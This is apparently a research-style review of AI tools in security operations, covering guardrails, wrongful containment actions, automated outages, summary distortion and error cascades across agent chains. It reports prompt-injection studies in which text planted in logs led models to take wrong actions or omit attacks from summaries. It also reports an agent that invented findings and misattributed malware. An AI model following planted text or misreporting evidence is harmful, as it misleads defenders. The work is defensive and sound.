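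The comparison covered GPT-4 without any guardrail, a version that checked only the format of proposals, and Agent-Lock:

| Measure | No guardrail | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats: correct action completed | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmless anomalies: wrong or destructive action | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Planted instructions and forged logs: wrong or destructive action | 22% | 18% | 0% |

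Agent-Lock prevented every violation but lost about four correct responses in 100. It added an average of 54 milliseconds to each decision, which is negligible next to the seconds the model takes to answer.

The zero violation rates come from few cases. Even if the 15 hostile cases were a random sample of real attacks, finding no violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of almost one in five. The same person designed the rules and the cases, and GPT-4 was an old model by 2026. The middle column is probably the most useful result for other teams. A format check alone reduced violations on the hostile cases only from 22% to 18%, and much of the remaining improvement came from a score for how much the system trusts each source of evidence.

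### When a well-formed action is wrong

The proposed block in the WEB-04 case would pass nearly all of these checks. "Block IP" is on the list, 203.0.113.7 is a valid address, and the template produces a harmless-looking command that calls a permitted program. It is the first such block that day, so neither the cooldown nor a budget prevents it. The address belongs to an outside hosting service, not a domain controller, and the SOC's monitoring doesn't depend on it. The firewall would apply the block, and the supplier would lose its connection.

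*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) calls some of these errors hallucinated actions, meaning actions that don't help to complete the task. Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist or shutting down a component unrelated to the incident would count, even if the command itself is valid.

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, measured how often models make such mistakes. Each model played the defender in 40 simulated incidents, in which an attacker stole a login through a phishing email, moved to other machines and tried to take data. The defender could search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user, so its actions already came from a fixed list. The simulator scored what the model did and ignored what it claimed in its report. Converted from percentages into incidents, the results were:

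| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with at least one wrong containment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 of 40 | 33 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 of 40 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 of 40 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 of 40 | 18 |

The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they usually acted against something harmless too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment action in 25 incidents, and in 18 of them (72%) at least one action was wrong, close to DeepSeek's 70%. Sonnet did investigate for longer, but it had fewer such incidents in total mainly because it acted less often, which in a real attack could leave the intruder free to continue.

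Planted instructions that imitated the language of security work also influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of cases, compared with 0% to 7% for crude commands to ignore the rules. The filter test by Koutidis and colleagues mostly used text that was easier to recognise than these imitations.

These rates don't carry over directly to a working SOC. The prompt listed every containment tool with an example of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes also didn't test human analysts for comparison, and newer models may use containment tools less readily. But the study supports the objection to relying on form, since a fixed list of actions did not stop the models from choosing the wrong targets.

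One response is to add a second check. *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for protecting vehicles, first checks each action against a fixed table of which actions suit which objectives. A separate model then decides whether the action serves its objective in the current situation. Both must approve the action, so the second model can block more actions but can't permit one that the table forbids. But this model reads a description of the situation, and text planted in that description could mislead it too.

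Ordinary code can check more than a proposal's form. For WEB-04, it could look up how many of the company's machines exchanged traffic with 203.0.113.7 in the past month, or compare the address with a list provided by suppliers. It could send the proposal to an analyst based on either result. It could also narrow the action to block the address only for WEB-04, leaving the supplier's connections to other machines intact. Such checks catch only the kinds of harm that someone anticipated.

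### Actions that can be undone or that expire

Some wrong actions will get through, so a team can favour actions that are easy to reverse. It can lift a block, reconnect an isolated machine or release a file from quarantine. But killing a process may permanently lose unsaved data, and the team can restore a deleted file only if there is a backup.

Agent-Lock requires every proposal to include a plan for undoing the action, but the model writes that plan and may get it wrong. It is safer to store a tested reversal with each action on the list. The system must also record the state before each action. For example, if an analyst had already blocked an address, undoing the AI tool's block should not remove the analyst's.

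*AgentSOC* (2026), another design for automated response, includes milder actions such as ending a login session, requiring a second proof of identity or watching the account. It starts in a dry-run mode, where it records the actions it would have taken without taking them, and it sends plans with a high expected impact to analysts.

A mistaken action does harm until someone notices it, even if it can be reversed. Making the action expire automatically limits that harm. For example, the firewall can remove a block after an hour unless a person extends it. In the WEB-04 case, the supplier would lose at most an hour of traffic, even if nobody connected the failure with the block. The tool must not be able to renew the block, or each new alert could add another hour.

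The time limit is a drawback when the tool was right to block the connection. If an intruder is using WEB-04, the connection reopens after an hour, and an attacker who knows the rule only has to wait. An expiring block is therefore useful mainly for delaying an attacker until an analyst can look at the case. It does little good if the block ends at four and the first analyst arrives at eight.

### Outages from automated enforcement

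Fixed rules can cause outages even when no language model is involved. Railway, which runs other firms' applications and databases, describes one such case in *Incident Report* (Over, 2026). On 11 February, the company wrote new rules to detect fraudulent use of its service. In a dry run at 12:35 UTC, the rules appeared to identify abuse correctly. Railway began a staged rollout at 14:33, and 14 minutes later engineers noticed that legitimate applications were shutting down.

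The rules were too broad and had stopped about 3% of the workloads on the platform, including customers' databases. Engineers withdrew the change at 14:56, but automatic recovery took until 18:31. Over describes rules and a heuristic and mentions no language model. Railway has since promised longer test periods and a safeguard that prevents enforcement against known legitimate types of process. Like the Tier-0 rule, this safeguard protects certain targets whatever the evidence against them.

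Microsoft's Defender made a similar error after an update on 30 April, when it classified genuine root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware, according to Underhill (2026) in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*. Windows uses such certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, and some administrators found that Defender had removed them. Microsoft attributed the error to its detection logic, and a later update was meant to restore the certificates automatically, according to Hanspal (2026) in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*. Neither account mentions a language model.

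The largest of these outages hit Railway again on 19 May, this time because of an automated action by Google Cloud, which hosted part of its systems. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Google wrongly suspended Railway's account along with many others. TechRadar adds in *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) that Google had detected a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, which would make the suspension a security response. The two sources differ on whether Google gave any warning. Neither explains how the automated system reached its decision, so it is unknown whether a language model was involved.

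Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, 19 minutes after Railway's monitoring first detected a failure, but the outage lasted about eight hours. The servers had stopped, and the disks, network and servers each had to be recovered separately. Railway's systems outside Google kept working from stored routing information, but that started to expire at 22:35, six minutes after Google restored access, and then those systems became unreachable too.

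InfoQ (2026) reports that customers also couldn't retrieve their database backups during the outage, because they needed Railway's dashboard or API and both were offline. Similarly, a company can be unable to reconnect its machines if the console for doing so relies on a login server that the AI tool has just isolated.

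## What summaries lose and distort

Many decisions in a SOC rely on a written summary, because few people return to the logs once someone has described them. Analysts have good reasons to let a model write it. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* pointed to the time analysts spend filling in report templates and summarising alerts. But a summary is shorter than the evidence, so the model must leave something out, and it may also change what it keeps.

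In the WEB-04 case, a model could shorten feed A's listing, "confidence 60, expired 14 November", to "known malicious address". An analyst who reads only the summary won't learn the confidence score or that the listing has expired, though the phrase is defensible because somebody did list the address as malicious.

### Four kinds of error

This error is a loss of qualification, in which a fact stays in the summary but its limits disappear. A summary can also omit a fact, attach it to the wrong source or machine (misattribution), or include something that appears nowhere in the evidence (invention). All four could happen to WEB-04:

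| Error | Evidence | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A supplier uses the same shared hosting address | No mention of the supplier |
| Loss of qualification | Listed with confidence 60, expired 14 November | "Known malicious address" |
| Misattribution | Feed B copied its listing from feed A | "Feed B independently confirmed the listing" |
| Invention | The log records one connection | "WEB-04 contacts the address every hour" |

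Inventions are the easiest of these to disprove, because an analyst who searches the log for hourly connections will find none. A misattributed fact can pass a quick check, because Feed B does list the address and looking it up there seems to confirm the sentence. An omission leaves no sentence to check. A lost qualification often makes the text read better, so a busy reviewer may approve of the change.

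### How qualifications disappear

The most detailed evidence on lost qualifications comes from science, not security. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the quantity or group that a finding applied to, moving a result from the past tense into the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

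One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. A model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

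Among 100 medical abstracts, 20 originals contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The newer models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them more often:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
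| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for most models and, across the whole study, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as trying not to think of something can make people think of it, but they didn't test this explanation.

The reported lack of a significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals offers limited reassurance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, twice that of the originals. The comparison used only 100 abstracts, and ChatGPT-4.5's nearly identical rate of 41% did count as significantly different.

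Human experts did better than the models. For 100 medical articles, the study compared summaries by three OpenAI and DeepSeek models with ones that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries, while the experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. These experts were specialists writing for other specialists, though, and a tired analyst may be less careful.

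The percentages probably overstate how many summaries would mislead a reader. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader conclusion even if nobody would act differently. In threat intelligence, however, tense can be crucial, because "was listed until 14 November" and "is listed" call for different responses. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, argue that such material is hard for models mainly because of the material itself, which comes from many contributors, entangles separate pieces of evidence and goes out of date.

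Models may sound certain partly because of how they are trained. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident ones, so the model learns to hedge less. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites earlier work that found a similar preference for decisiveness. It also cites a 2023 test in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, whatever the quality of the explanation.

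Newer evidence suggests that some qualifications survive better than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined how shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos affected expressions of doubt. Conversational hedges became rarer, while formal ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this also holds in a SOC, a model may keep a feed's formal "suspected" but drop a colleague's ticket note that "this might just be the backup job", even though the note could easily be more useful.

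### Wrong details from long threat reports

A summary also has to get names, dates and other particulars right. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested this on a collection of 350 reports about attacks by known groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas the earlier studies they reviewed had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract four items from each report. The ranges below cover the three models when they received no worked examples:

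| Item | Correct items that the models found | Models' answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 87–90% | 67–72% |
| How the attackers got in | 74–83% | 53–68% |

The models found most of the vulnerabilities the attackers had used but missed at least one in ten, and around three in ten of those they named were wrong. A team that patched from such a list would leave some of the exploited flaws open and spend part of its time on flaws the attackers hadn't used.

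Mezzi and colleagues attribute many of the errors to other material in the reports. An account of one attack often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other methods the same group used elsewhere, so a model can attach a true detail to the wrong attack. In one report on the group APT37, some wording suggests that the attackers got in through a link in a targeted email, while other wording makes it seem unknown how they got in. A person reading the whole report can work out that the email link is correct.

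Worked examples and extra training gave mixed results. Extra training raised Gemini's accuracy on how the attackers got in from 68% to 89%, but the share of campaigns that GPT-4o found fell from 72% to 58%. GPT-4o's stated probabilities were also a poor guide to which answers to trust. For vulnerabilities, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average.

The paper's claim that the models are inconsistent has less support. When the researchers repeated the extraction task ten times, average scores varied by at most two percentage points. A model that repeats the same wrong answer may be the bigger problem, because an analyst who asks again will take the repetition as confirmation.

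These are 2024 models, and their task was to fill in fields rather than write prose. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to SOC work, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, which discusses that study, summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote together, the work took less effort and the summaries became more readable and consistent.

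### Drafted reports in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* compares a model's drafts with the reports that analysts finally filed. The study lasted about 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts were students working part-time. Two doctoral researchers joined as Tier 1 analysts and built an investigating agent called the Companion. It ran the usual queries and lookups, traced the device and its owner, and then drafted a report. All its tools were read-only, and the model ran on the SOC's own hardware.

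For the last four months, the researchers let experienced analysts use the Companion when they chose. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through it between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them ran 100 of those. The two researchers then categorized what had happened to each draft.

The Companion's verdict matched the analyst's on 72 tickets, or 67%. On another 29, one of them was uncertain and the other was not. The remaining seven were outright conflicts. The published counts give this breakdown:

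| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts often knew things that the Companion couldn't look up. Of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign, 15 came from the same kind of alert, which flags a service that lets people reach a private machine from outside. The service can be a sign of an attack, but at a university it is often part of a student's project.

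The first row deserves more suspicion than the others. Analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, but they had read the draft before deciding, and nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The verdicts may all have been right, but if the Companion had missed an attack and the analyst had trusted it, the study would have counted the result as agreement.

### A malware sample that was never on the machine

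In all seven conflicts, the Companion labelled the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers consider six of these to be matters of judgement. Five were about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic pattern was suspicious.

The seventh was a clear error. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless public service that tells visitors their own internet address. The alert fired because programs that steal passwords and other data also use such services. For background, the alert linked to a page about one of these programs, identified by its hash, or file fingerprint. Nothing connected that file to the machine.

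The Companion nevertheless looked up the hash and wrote its report as though the malware had been found there. It named the program and wrote that the traffic matched the program's behaviour, even though the same draft noted a few lines away that a search had found no matching activity on the machine.

This is a clear case of misattribution. The hash did belong to malware, so looking it up in an outside service would have strengthened the false impression. The useful check was whether the file had ever been on that machine.

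On another ticket, the Companion invented a website name. The alert concerned a pattern in website names, and the draft listed a specific name that fitted the pattern but appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. Nothing in the draft distinguished the invented name from a real finding, so the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the name had come from. The Companion also made two invalid tool calls, but those produced visible errors.

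The study can't establish how common such errors are, because it measured how analysts used the drafts rather than whether each sentence was true, and the analysts chose which tickets to submit. The researchers found one misattribution that caused a verdict conflict and one invention, but drafts that everyone accepted may contain others.

### How a draft becomes the official record

Analysts usually kept most of the Companion's wording, but in 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action, usually leaving the analysis above it almost untouched. The median similarity between the words of a draft and those of the final report was 96.7%. Analysts used the text essentially verbatim in 35 tickets, used part of it in 63, and wrote their own in ten.

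Even two independently written reports on the same incident score about 50%, because they share addresses, machine names and technical terms. A summary can also score high and still be wrong, because removing the word "not" would reverse a finding but hardly change the score.

High reuse is also poor evidence of accuracy, because analysts responded strongly to presentation. Before the Companion attached screenshots of its lookups, they ran only three tickets through it in four weeks. Once it did, they used it far more, although its investigations were much the same. Median reuse was 69.8% under the original instructions and 94.2% under a version that changed only the layout. A draft that looks like the analyst's own work is easier to file, but the researchers didn't assign the versions at random, so other differences may have contributed.

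Screenshots help against fabricated evidence, because this text-only model couldn't fake an image of an outside service's page. They help less against misattribution, because a screenshot of the hash's page would have been genuine but irrelevant to the Windows machine.

A filed report carries the analyst's name, so the next shift, an auditor or the owner of the affected machine will reasonably assume that a person established the facts in it. In the WEB-04 case, an analyst might correctly decide against a block, delete the recommendation and close the ticket, but leave "known malicious address" in the description. A colleague who searches old tickets for 203.0.113.7 in January would find that phrase under the analyst's name, without the confidence value or the date.

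People remove qualifications as well. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. They may well have had good reasons, such as knowing that students often use the service in question. But unless they write the reason down, a later reader can't tell whether they relied on local knowledge or were rushing.

Reviews were probably quick, too. The two heaviest users took a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes to close a ticket, including the time the Companion took to run. All three main users felt that it saved them time. The researchers put their estimates at 30% to 50%, but these depend on how long the analysts remembered manual work taking. Analysts would lose some of that saving if they checked every sentence against the logs.

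### When outside text changes the summary

The errors described so far occur without an attacker, but an outsider can also distort a summary by planting text in a log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how four types of planted text affected GPT-4o-mini, a small model, when it labelled log entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Each test used 120 malicious entries.

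They counted an attack on a summary as successful if the model followed the inserted text, left out the malicious activity, or reached a harmless conclusion that the log contradicted. For labels, success meant "benign", and for recommendations it meant advising against action. The average success rates across the four types of text were:

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
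| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| Marking and filtering suspicious text | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Marking and constrained output | 12% | 16% | 8% |

Constrained output forces the answer into one of a few prewritten forms. In the worst summary condition, it lowered the success rate from 96% without defences to 38%. The model could no longer write freely, but it could still select a form that played down the attack. Filtering worked somewhat better against this text, lowering the rate to 27%.

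A model can go wrong in more ways when it writes a summary than when it assigns a label, because it also selects which facts to include and how strongly to word them. In the 96% condition, none of the summaries carried an explicit benign label. Most omitted the attack or softened it, so a monitoring program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

One of the four types of text had no effect in any test, and the model's summaries of those entries still conveyed the attack, so the omissions weren't simply the result of a weak model writing poor summaries. But the averages depend on the mix of texts, and summaries weren't more vulnerable in every comparison. One type led the undefended model to label 68% of malicious entries as benign, but succeeded 49% of the time when the task was to write a summary.

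Pandey and Bhujang tested one older small model on synthetic logs, so their percentages don't describe the tools that SOCs use in late 2026. Real logs contain cut-off lines and product-specific fields, which could help or hinder an attacker. Barnes's tests with planted text used newer models, but they measured containment actions rather than summaries.

### Keeping the details that matter

One way to prevent omissions is to give the model a list of what each summary must contain. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) describes a summarising step that explicitly requires details such as indicators of compromise, victims and attackers' methods, and adjusts the level of detail to the task. The paper doesn't name confidence values or expiry dates among these details. A summary could therefore include 203.0.113.7 and meet the requirements, but omit both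 facts that weaken the case against the address.

Some systems summarise repeatedly, which makes an early omission harder to recover. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes an incident-analysis system that splits long analyses into segments, summarises the first, and carries that summary into the next. This is meant to remove repetition and keep the model's attention on important findings. But the summary may omit a date that seems unimportant in the first segment and becomes relevant in a later one.

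Changing a model's settings helps less. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Mezzi and colleagues also used a temperature of zero, but their models still made many factual errors.

A team doesn't need to rely on the model to repeat values that already exist as fields. Ordinary code can copy "confidence 60, expired 14 November" from feed A into the ticket beside the model's text, so an analyst can see that "known malicious address" overstates the evidence. The same code can compare the expiry date with the time of the connection and add a warning. This doesn't work for a doubt that appears only in a colleague's note, so the ticket should also include or link to the original note.

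## How errors pass along a chain of tools and models

An AI tool's conclusion usually depends on several earlier steps. In the WEB-04 case, one step looks up 203.0.113.7 in the threat feeds, another summarises the listings, a model sets a severity from the summary, and a playbook acts on the severity. Each step treats the previous step's output as fact. If the summary leaves out a listing's expiry date, the model can reason correctly from the summary and still set the severity too high.

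### Five steps at 97%

Suppose a chain has five steps and each is right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

About one case in seven therefore contains at least one error. If each step is correct with probability *p*, all *n* steps are correct with probability *pⁿ*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a chain can be before the chance of a flawless run falls to one half. That length is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, or about 23 steps at 97% accuracy per step and 69 steps, three times as many, at 99%.

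The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that no step corrects an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and all three are doubtful.

Errors are often related because some cases are hard at every step. An unfamiliar log format can confuse both the model that summarises an alert and the model that judges it. If each of five steps is 97% accurate, the chance that all five are right ranges from 85%, when no case contains more than one error, to 97%, when the errors all fall on the same cases. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises a similar objection to multiplying accuracies across the successive words of a model's answer, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through.

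Accuracy can also fall from one step to the next. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100.

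Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this problem, and one version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. A SOC with a current reasoning model therefore has less reason to worry about the model repeating its own mistakes. But the researchers supplied a correct list and a correct plan, so the experiment doesn't show that such a model would reject a wrong premise from another tool.

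Later steps can also correct earlier errors. For example, an analyst who opens feed A's listing before approving the block on 203.0.113.7 recovers the missing date. The share of cases with a wrong result can therefore be lower than the 14% with an error somewhere in the chain.

### Following 346 errors through four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted errors near the start of a chain of four agents, each with a fixed task, and measured how many errors reached the end. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Only the researcher had access to the filings.

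The test used 140 financial questions. A script changed 346 figures in the researcher's output, two or three per question, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods is changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer approves a report that is consistent but wrong.

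Singh and Pawar looked for the errors after each step in two ways. One was a model judge, GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct figures. The other was ordinary code that compared the numbers with reference values:

| Output checked | Found by the model judge | Found by the code | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
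| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came when the analyst calculated new figures from the raw ones. A reader can check $71.2 billion directly against a filing, but to check "an 8.3% increase" they must first find the figures used to calculate it.

Part of the decline may have occurred simply because some errors dropped out of the text, so no check could find them. In a later experiment with a different model, 39.3% of the errors had disappeared from the final report even though no checks were run. Singh and Pawar count the 82 errors that neither method found at the end as having survived undetected, but some may no longer have been in the report.

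They also tested four other models as judges of the researcher's output, where errors are easiest to find. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. The judges found wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can plausibly be 13% higher or lower. Wrong IP addresses are probably also hard to detect, because 203.0.113.17 looks as plausible as 203.0.113.7 to a model that can't check the log.

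### Checks between the steps

The last experiment compared a chain without checks, one with a single check at the end, and one with a check after each of the first three agents. The checks used code to compare numbers with reference values, allowing a difference of up to 2%. When a check between agents found an error, it marked the value and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

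| Result | No checks | Final check only | Checks between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Of the 346 errors, 210 reached the final report when there were no checks, 202 when there was a final check, and 56 when there were checks between the steps. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one at all.

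However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of when the checks happen. The checks between steps could detect and correct errors, but the final check could only detect them because no agent came after it. The small difference between the final check and no check is therefore probably variation between runs. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for correction, with access to the same reference values.

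Finding an error also did not always remove it. The check after the researcher found 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the chain without checks. Of the 266 errors that at least one check found, 87 left a gap in the report because the wrong value disappeared but the agent didn't use the right one. These gaps help explain the lower quality score, which came from a model that judged internal consistency without knowing the correct figures. Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the correct value directly into the next agent's input.

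The checks raised just one false alarm in 266 interventions. But they depended on previously established reference values, and the experiment did not cover errors smaller than 5%.

### Why the formula and the measurement differ

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors survive. It multiplies the shares that escape each check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The check after the researcher missed 24.6% of the errors, the one after the analyst missed 48.3%, and the one after the writer missed 89.3%. The formula therefore predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive all three checks, but the measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to changes in number format, rounding and units, which caused the checks to miss some errors.

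Their own data suggest a larger problem. Multiplying the shares assumes that the checks miss errors independently. If they did, the three together would find 89.4% of errors. They found 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% found by the check after the researcher alone. The checks used the same method and mostly missed the same errors. It is fairer to compare the formula's 10.6% with the 23.1% that all three checks missed, which is more than twice as many.

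The 16.2% is the share of errors that were still in the final report. Eighty errors escaped every check but only 56 errors reached the final report, so at least 24 disappeared without a check finding them. Other errors may have reached the report after a check had found them. The prediction is fairly close to the measured survival rate partly because these two effects offset each other.

Most of the 89.3% of errors that the last check did not find were already gone from the writer's output when it ran. Only 24.6% of the original 346 errors were still there, and the check found 10.7% of the 346, or roughly four in ten of those remaining. The 89.3% is therefore weak evidence for Singh and Pawar's reading that an error is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a written report.

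### What this might mean for a SOC

Singh and Pawar tested only financial questions, so applying their results to security is an inference. The percentages are unlikely to be the same, but the mechanism plausibly applies to facts with a definite original value, such as an address, a file hash, a feed's confidence score or an expiry date. In the WEB-04 case, code could restore feed A's date and confidence score before a model sets the severity.

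A statement such as "the traffic looks suspicious" has no reference value. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes confidence inflation, in which one step produces a tentative result and the next treats it as certain. For WEB-04, "listed with confidence 60, expired 14 November" might become "listed as malicious", then "in contact with an attacker's server", and finally "high severity".

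Mishra also explains why checking each step against the one before it can fail. "High severity" is a reasonable conclusion from "in contact with an attacker's server", so a check that compares only those two statements will pass it even if the second is false. Mishra proposes also comparing later steps with the evidence retrieved at the start. Mishra acknowledges that such chains are hard to measure, because an error at one step may not have caused the error at the next.

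A team could also avoid some of the rewriting by passing values between programs as fields and writing prose only for the human reader. Singh and Pawar mention this alternative but did not test it.

### When later models correct earlier ones

A longer chain doesn't always produce more errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten general topics, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split the answers into claims and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, based on reference facts and a model's judgement. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

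Tracking individual claims from one model to the next gave a more detailed picture:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error persisted | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next model deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next model spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

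Outright correction was the most common outcome, but some of the improvement came from deletion, which can leave an answer with fewer useful facts as well as fewer doubtful claims. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three steps. A single model working alone scored 0.792, and one that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.815.

The order of the models also affected the results. In the main experiment, the three-model chains began with GPT-5.3 and ended with LLaMA 3 70B, so the fall in the score reflects both revision and the difference between those two models. When the researchers varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. The last two scores are still lower, and therefore better, than GPT-5.3's score of about 0.418 at the start of a chain, which suggests that revision did help.

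The apparent conflict with Singh and Pawar's results is probably due to differences in the information available to the later models. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every model the original question and all the earlier answers. They also used topics covered in the models' training data, so a later model could detect a false statement about photosynthesis. The expiry date of feed A's listing of 203.0.113.7 is not in any model's training data, so a later step in a SOC is more likely to correct an error about it if that step can open the original record.

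### A message passed on 100 times

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested what happens when each model receives only the latest version of a text. They translated short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times, using models with seven to nine billion parameters.

In one example, the original text describes a lorry driver who is fined after slabs fall off his vehicle and write off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, the car is damaged and worth up to £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus is fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. By the hundredth, a small car receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

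Distortion depended heavily on the language. For news articles translated by the Llama model, the factual score fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai. Adding another model didn't reliably help. A mixture of Llama and Mistral did slightly worse through French than either model alone, but through Thai it did better than Mistral and worse than Llama. Texts also drifted when models rephrased them in English.

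Two simple precautions reduced the losses. With the temperature near zero, the French translations lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or modify details also preserved more of the facts. A stable text can still be wrong, because a detail lost in the first round is not recovered in later rounds.

These are small, older models, and a SOC is unlikely to rewrite a ticket 100 times, so the first few rounds are more relevant. A tool might translate a foreign-language threat report, summarise it and then rewrite the summary for a customer. Each step could add or drop a detail such as "up to".

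### Why reassurance can be riskier than a warning

Models in a chain also have to decide how far to trust other tools. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied this with models that look for vulnerabilities in code. The models received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

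The study used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. It covered 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits. It mainly compared false and true notes about the same operations in the same function, so the presence of a note couldn't explain the difference in results.

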